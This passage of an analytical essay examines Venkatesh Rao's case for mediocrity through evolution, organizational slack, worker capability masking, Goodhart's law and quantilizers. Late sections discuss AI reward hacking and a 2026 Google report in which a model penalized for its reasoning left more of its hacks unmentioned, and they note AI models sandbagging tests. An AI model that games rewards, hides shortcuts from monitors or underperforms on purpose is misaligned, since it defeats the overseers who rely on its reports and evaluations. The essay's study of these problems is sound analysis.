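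Alexander thinks groups can solve this problem if they have rules and can punish people who break them. Tenure lets university researchers spend years on work that produces nothing at first. Japan's high tariffs on foreign cars after the Second World War gave its carmakers time to work out better methods. Alexander also warns against too much protection, since better methods spread only if there is some competition.

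Rao hopes we could reach a mediocratopia by hustling less, but a person whose rivals are all working at full effort may lose a job or a customer long before their reserves become useful. If Alexander is right, changing people's attitudes won't be enough, and a society that wants its members to hold back has to protect them while they do.

The dinosaur example doesn't settle the matter in Rao's favour either. Birds had existed for more than 80 million years when the asteroid struck, so flight was by then a well-developed ability that they relied on to live. They weren't competing with Tyrannosaurus for food. Many kinds of bird died out too, as did the small feathered dinosaurs that couldn't fly. Velociraptor, which Rao lists among the excellent casualties, was roughly the size of a turkey and had disappeared several million years earlier. Rao does say that early flight was already somewhat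 useful. If so, it lasted because it was useful, and the example is little evidence about abilities that are only a burden until disaster comes.

### Slow programs that win

The closest thing to an experiment on "survival of the mediocre" is a computer simulation. Claus Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, used small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They started 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor. Both populations in a pair had the same environment, but one had four times the mutation rate. In 12 pairs, the main type that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower type won once the rate was high enough.

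The slower programs won because mutations did them less harm. Suppose a fast type makes 15 copies and a slow type makes 10. If mutations ruin 10% of the fast type's copies and 4% of the slow type's, the fast type leads by 13.5 intact copies to 9.6. If a higher mutation rate raises those losses to 50% and 20%, the slow type leads by 8 to 7.5. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because they picture the fast type on a high, narrow peak, where any step leads sharply down, and the slow type on a lower, flatter one.

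This supports a claim similar to Rao's, but not the same one. The slow programs coped better with a steady supply of copying errors in an environment that didn't change. That ability is useful, but it isn't a reserve for unknown purposes. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* adds that when mutation is high enough, the flattest can be the fittest. On this view, selection still favours whatever does best under current conditions.

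Flat types don't always win, either. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep populations beat flat ones in every pairing except one, where the steep population was already close to the mutation rate at which it would break down.

*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* comes closer to Rao's claim because it tested digital organisms in changing environments, and it found what its title states. But the changes came in cycles. A population can adapt to a cycle by going through it many times, but it has no such chance to adapt to an asteroid strike.

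There is also evidence that natural selection is bad at favoring long-term benefits. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that selection doesn't settle on the mutation rate that would be best in the long run. Harmful mutations hurt a population in every generation, whereas useful ones help later. This is the same objection Blissex raised about competing species, applied to mutation.

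Daniel Milo's book *Good Enough* (2019) also defends mediocrity in nature, but on the grounds that natural selection tolerates a great deal of excess and many traits that don't benefit the organisms that have them. Even if Milo is right, a trait can persist because it does too little harm to matter. Rao needs the stronger claim that spare traits help organisms survive.

### What slack does for companies

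Companies are a better test of Rao's advice, because people can decide how much slack to keep. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations. They proposed that innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls, and they report in *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997) that their survey data support this. Too little slack keeps people from trying anything that might fail, while too much makes them complacent and leads managers to stop weeding out bad projects.

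This fits Rao's advice to be only moderately fat, and it weighs against the idea that more fat is always safer. But the study measured innovation, not whether slack helps a company last. A survey also can't easily show whether slack produced the new ideas or inventive departments had won bigger budgets. *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation* (Terry Mousa and Chowdhury, 2014) instead used company accounts, covering US public firms from 1993 to 2011. It found a similar pattern between financial slack and spending on research and development, including in downturns, though that spending doesn't show whether the firms invented anything.

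In *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, Carnes, Xu and colleagues say the evidence on slack and general company performance is mixed. They suggest that the effect of slack depends on whether a firm uses it to compete. Rao's fat has no intended use, so it may be the kind of slack that helps performance least in ordinary years.

The Covid-19 pandemic was closer to the kind of surprise Rao has in mind. *Exploring the role of organizational slack in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) followed listed US manufacturers over twelve quarters and found that slack reduced the damage to their performance. *Building Resilience In Family Firms* compared listed Chinese family firms' 2020 results with their results from 2017 to 2019. In a sample of 2,292 firms, it found that results fell less at those with more financial slack.

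These studies are the best support for Rao here, since few of the firms can have been saving for a pandemic. But they measure how far performance fell, not which firms survived. The Chinese study also measured financial slack, which is closer to Apple's bank account than to Rao's fat. Management researchers distinguish spare cash from slack that a firm has absorbed into its operations, such as extra staff or an unnecessary department. Rao recommends the absorbed kind, and a firm can't quickly turn an unnecessary department into wages. The Stockholm School of Economics' *How "slack" helps nonprofits stay resilient and true to their mission* makes a similar distinction for charities, saying they need "tappable slack", or resources they can use when something goes wrong.

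*The silence of the slacked* (2025) argues that the slack protecting a firm from outside shocks can also weaken the signals that would make it notice a problem and look for a solution. This is a particular problem for Rao, because his mediocre player learns which rules matter by breaking them and feeling the consequences. A company with enough money to absorb the loss of a few customers, for example, may not ask why they left.

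## Hidden capability, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

An employer who can see that a worker is holding back will want to use the spare capacity. In part 5 (Ribbonfarm, June 2019), Rao recommends hiding it. He calls this "capability masking", and it is the main part of what people usually call sandbagging.

Rao starts by observing that people often have to promise their best when doing their best isn't in their interest. Job candidates say they will give everything, and salespeople say they are offering the best deal possible. Suppose a worker can deliver 100 units a week but wants to deliver 70. She could promise 70 and hit it every week, but Rao thinks this precision would reveal that she was holding back, since people working at their limit don't hit a target exactly. Her promise therefore has to differ from both what she can do and what she intends to do. In "Type 1" masking, she promises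 80, delivers 70 and apologizes, perhaps after making some visible mistakes on purpose. In "Type 2", she promises 60, delivers 70 and says she got lucky.

Her choice depends on how much she wants to deliver, how much more she thinks the boss could make her deliver, and what she wants the boss to expect next time. Each type eventually stops working. A worker who keeps falling short of 80 gets a reputation for being unreliable, and after she has beaten 60 by the same amount for a dozen weeks, nobody will believe it was luck.

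The boss also hides the limits of his power. Suppose he acts as though he could make her deliver 90, when she would quit if he demanded more than 75. He doesn't know how much she is holding back, and she doesn't know how far he could push her. If he pushes, he may expose his weakness, and if she openly refuses, she may find out that he wasn't bluffing. So they settle on 70, and each pretends to believe the other. Rao calls this "Mutually Assured Mediocrity". It breaks down when the boss has almost total power or almost none. A Pharaoh with an army of slave drivers doesn't need to bluff, and nobody dares to sandbag. A boss with almost no power faces increasingly open slacking, until he makes a show of force that hurts him too or his staff rebel.

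Rao thinks this arrangement is good for society because it gets things done with little energy and discourages people from claiming abilities they don't have. But only the worker is understating anything. The boss is overstating his power, which is the "fake it till you make it" behaviour that Rao says masking protects us from. The arrangement also makes the reserve less useful to the organization. If the factory floods, a boss who thinks 80 is the worker's limit won't know he can ask for 100, so the organization gets the extra output only if she offers it.

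### When good results raise the target

Economists have a simpler explanation for why workers hold back, which they call the ratchet effect. People avoid good results if those results will raise their next target. Soviet factory managers, for example, were wary of beating the plan by much because planners would demand more the following year. Martin Weitzman modelled the problem in 1980. Rao doesn't use the term, but it fits his point about what the boss will expect next time.

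Suppose a company pays a worker £10 for each unit above her target and deducts £10 for each unit below it. Every year it moves the target halfway towards what she made the year before. Her target and her output are both 70. If she makes 80 one year, she earns an extra £100. But the next target is 75, so if she goes back to making 70 she loses £50, then £25 the year after, then £12.50, and so on. If she stays long enough, the losses add up to almost £100, and she gains almost nothing from the ten extra units. The ratchet is also why it helps to credit luck for a good year, since a boss has no reason to raise a target after a fluke.

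Workers do behave this way. In the 1940s the sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a machine shop and found that men on well-paid piecework stopped at an informal quota, because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more. But they were still optimizing, because they chose the output that would pay best over time. If the company could have convinced them it would never cut the rate, they would have lost their reason for stopping. They held back because the bonus was badly designed, and their reason didn't depend on anything unforeseeable happening later.

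Some of Rao's readers disliked the idea. One commenter, Tomonthebeach, asked what either side gained from "a duplicitous fraud". He wrote that people build careers by exceeding customers' expectations, that a supplier whose fix is suboptimal won't be invited back, and that he would fire an employee who behaved like this.

Another commenter, Greg, replied that the two sides are negotiating how far to go beyond solving the problem. A customer may prefer a cheap repair now to an expensive one that also prevents every future fault, and the supplier gets repeat business. Josh W replied that if your staff do 5 per cent better than you expect every year, you should expect 5 per cent more, at which point they will no longer exceed your expectations. So anyone who consistently exceeds expectations, including the employee Tomonthebeach would promote, must be keeping those expectations below what they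 can do. Josh W also described freelancers who automate a task while the client still thinks of it as a big job. In theory the client should accept the price, but clients who find out how little work is involved tend to push for a lower one.

A reader called Ivo asked what "optimal" performance means, because few people can keep up their peak. Someone who works at full capacity for two hours and does menial work for the other six gets two hours' worth of peak work done, while someone who works at 80 per cent for six hours gets 4.8 hours' worth done. Measured over a day, the second worker isn't holding back.

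I agree with Josh W about expectations, but keeping your costs private is different from faking a mistake. A plumber who charges £200 for a repair that costs him £100 has still repaired the pipe. If he botches a joint so he can apologize, the customer is worse off. Tomonthebeach's objection is therefore a good argument against Type 1 masking, especially where customers can compare suppliers and leave. It is weaker against a worker who promises 60 and delivers 70, and it doesn't apply to one who openly agrees to deliver 70 and declines to do more.

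### Four ways for a measure to fail

The ratchet is one problem with turning a measure into a target. Goodhart's law is the broader principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. Rao doesn't name the law in part 5 or in the 2018 essay, so the comparison is this report's. His blog had already covered the law in David Manheim's "Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard" (June 2016).

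Goodhart's law could support mediocrity if a measure that fails under pressure would work when people pushed less hard, but that depends on why the measure fails. Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). As an example, a call centre might want to help its callers but judge staff by how many calls they take an hour.

In the regressional variant, the person with the highest count this month is probably both good at the job and lucky enough to have had easy calls, so the count overstates how good they are. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Staff who take ten calls an hour may know the products better than staff who take eight, but someone who takes forty must be hanging up on people. In the causal variant, an intervention changes the measure but not the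 quality it is meant to track. Knowledgeable staff finish calls quickly, but a machine that cuts off every call after five minutes raises the count without teaching the staff anything. In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims exploits the measure, as when staff ask their friends to ring and hang up.

Restraint clearly helps in the extremal case. Suppose the share of callers who get help falls linearly, from everyone at a very slow pace to nobody at 20 calls an hour. Staff who take n calls an hour then help n(1 − n/20) people. They help 5 people an hour at 10 calls and only 3.75 at 15. But they help only 3.2 at 4 calls, so staff can hold back too much as well. In the causal case, cutting off fewer calls does less damage, but training the staff would be better. In the adversarial case, a smaller bonus gives people less reason to cheat, though checking which calls were genuine may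 work better.

The regressional case gives no reason for restraint at all, at least in its simplest form. Let each candidate's score be value plus error, where both are independent, have an average of zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance. Half of any unusually high score is then luck on average:

expected value = score / 2

If you pick a candidate who scores 4, you should expect a value of only 2. The highest score is still the best choice, because a candidate who scores 2 has an expected value of only 1.

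This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that large errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose value and ordinary error both have a standard deviation of 1, but one score in a hundred comes from a faulty test whose errors are ten times as large. The expected value is about 1.5 for a score of 3 and 1.9 for a score of 4, but it falls back to 1.5 for a score of 5 and to 0.3 for a score of 6. A score of 8 almost certainly comes from the faulty test, and its expected value is below 0.1. The sensible choice here is a candidate who did well but not spectacularly. Someone who knows enough about the errors to see this, and picks the candidate who scored 4, is maximizing expected value.

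### Choosing at random from the good options

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) formalizes restraint as a way to limit optimization in AI systems. A quantilizer takes a set of ordinary actions, such as those a careful person might take, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction, q, whereas a maximizer always picks the action that scores highest on its measure.

Suppose a careful employee might propose any of 1,000 plans with equal probability. One plan would cause £1 million of damage, but the measure doesn't count the damage and ranks that plan first. A maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so its chance of picking the disaster is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the employee.

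This gives a general guarantee. A quantilizer makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary set, so for any cost that is never negative:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an ordinary action

In the example, the expected cost is £1,000 for an ordinary plan, at most £10,000 for the quantilizer's and £1 million for the maximizer's. The quantilizer's limit holds even if nobody knows beforehand which plan is dangerous. Taylor also proved that no other method offering the same protection against every possible cost gets a higher expected score.

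The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If one in ten of the employee's plans is disastrous, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 may pick only disastrous plans. The risk also adds up over repeated decisions, so a hundred like the one above could have an expected cost of £1 million. A smaller q improves the expected score but weakens the protection.

A quantilizer resembles Rao's "mediocre mediocre" player in that it doesn't aim for the top. But it keeps nothing in reserve, and it still needs a stated measure and a chosen value of q. The mathematics supports holding back because the current measure may be wrong. It doesn't address Rao's reason for holding back, which is that the game may change.

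### The Lebowski theorem

In his 2018 Ribbonfarm essay, Rao quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", which holds that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task that is harder than hacking its reward function, the measure that training teaches it to maximize. Rao calls this a perfect definition of mediocrity for computers. The theorem, which Rao guesses is named after the film *The Big Lebowski*, is a joke with a serious point, and nobody has proved it.

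Rao's evidence is a set of cases, collected by the writer Janelle Shane, in which programs did something their designers hadn't intended. Some exploited tiny rounding errors in a simulated world to get energy from nothing. Others rewrote the rules of their game from inside it, or obeyed the rules in ways that defeated their purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Rao describes these programs as slacking, phoning it in and "sandbagging performance evaluations".

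Peter Le Bek, a commenter, saw a contradiction. He wrote that a mediocre person who finds an unenforced rule "doesn't aggressively optimize to exploit it", but a computer does. He added that a program trained to exploit rounding errors would adapt badly once somebody fixed the bug.

Le Bek is right. Rao defines mediocrity as resisting optimization and holding back reserves, and the program does neither. It pursued the highest score it could find and depends completely on one flaw in its environment, so it is more like the specialist that dies out. It looks lazy only compared with the task its designers intended. "Sandbagging" is also the wrong word, because it means scoring lower than one could, whereas a reward hacker gets a higher score than its work deserves.

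Rao could fall back on the example of the restaurant with chicken stock in its soup, which resembles reward hacking because both satisfy whatever somebody checks and ignore the rest. But he had the most trouble distinguishing this part of his idea from optimization. Programs that hack their rewards are mediocre if mediocrity means getting away with things, but they are nearly the opposite by the definition he gave in 2019.

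Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published when the model was released in October, describes a more recent case. In a small training run, not used for any released model, Google penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

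If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to leave more hacks unmentioned.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The model's writing was a fairly good guide to when it took shortcuts, until the training targeted that writing. A manager who punishes employees for admitting that they cut corners can expect a similar result. Rao's worker, however, conceals an ability rather than a shortcut. AI models have also scored below their ability on some tests, which is closer to capability masking.

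### What computers find hard

In 2018, Rao did not think these programs threatened anyone. He wrote that they could be mediocre inside a game but hadn't learned to compete at mediocrity in the open world. His argument begins with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find chess and logic easy but struggle to open a door or walk down a street. Rao thought the second kind of problem had turned out to need only more computing power. Careful programming can handle rule-bound work, and machine learning can handle games like Go, which have vast numbers of possibilities. Both have tight boundaries. He concluded that it was still hard for computers to be mediocre, which means playing the current game half-heartedly and slipping out of it into new ones. He called this "Moravec's Wedge".

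Less than five years later, he announced that computers had crossed a large part of this gap. Contraptions' *The Dawn of Mediocre Computing*, written two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, declares that AI has reached parity with mediocre human writers. Rao's unkind example of such a writer is the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks. The essay defines mediocre computing as computing that aims to match mediocre people in "realish" domains, such as offices, roads and shops, where things happen that the rules don't cover and an adequate performance is enough to get by. A child can run in front of a self-driving car, for example. Rao argues that matching ordinary people in these domains is harder and more useful than beating champions at chess, where no unknown piece can appear on the board.

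Rao has again changed what he means by mediocrity. In 2018 he said that Turing's remark about building a mediocre brain was mistaken because it treated mediocrity as a position on a scale. In 2022 he quotes the same remark and makes parity with average people the right standard for AI. ChatGPT met that standard by writing ordinary essays, but its makers had trained it by gradient descent, the method that Rao uses elsewhere as his picture of optimization. Heavy optimization can therefore produce middling work, so ChatGPT's success is weak evidence about whether computers can hold back.

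The essay opened Contraptions' *Mediocre Computing*, a series that seeks one theory to cover AI, cryptocurrency, robotics and virtual worlds. In Contraptions' *State of the Studio 2022*, Rao called it probably his "most contrarian uphill battle". Contraptions' *Computing as an Infinite Game* goes further than the opening essay and says that people are now teaching computers to continue the game rather than win it. Rao reasons that these technologies have no natural end point. A blockchain, for example, is a record that its users expect to extend indefinitely. But having no end point is different from holding back, which is what Rao recommends to people, because a record can grow forever without anything in it holding back.

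In *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation in evolution*, a later interview with Sheffield, Rao gives another reason to care about mediocre machines. Nobody worries that aeroplanes will take up philosophy, he says, because they do one thing extremely well. Language models do many things clumsily, in a human way, which he takes as a sign of broader potential. His household uses ChatGPT for modest tasks, such as identifying electronic parts from photographs and answering his wife's questions about face creams. He advises adding "yet" to any statement about what AI can't do, but he doubts that a general superintelligence is possible, because he doesn't think intelligence is a single general thing.

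The "yet" applies to his own claim from 2018. By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks in open settings, such as software projects where they had to get around obstacles nobody had listed for them. If being mediocre means muddling through work with loose rules, this is no longer especially hard for computers. Rao has acted on this. In 2022 he thought he could just about get away with publishing ChatGPT's text as his own, and since 5 September 2026 he has told readers of Contraptions to assume that AI had some part in everything there.

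If mediocrity means keeping something back to stay in play, the claim is still largely untested, because other people usually set agents' goals and pay for their electricity. Rao's 2022 essay contains a better test, a self-driving taxi that earns enough in fares to pay for its own charging and repairs. But that would show only that the taxi could support itself. We would also have to see what it did with its earnings from a good month to tell whether it was mediocre in Rao's original sense.
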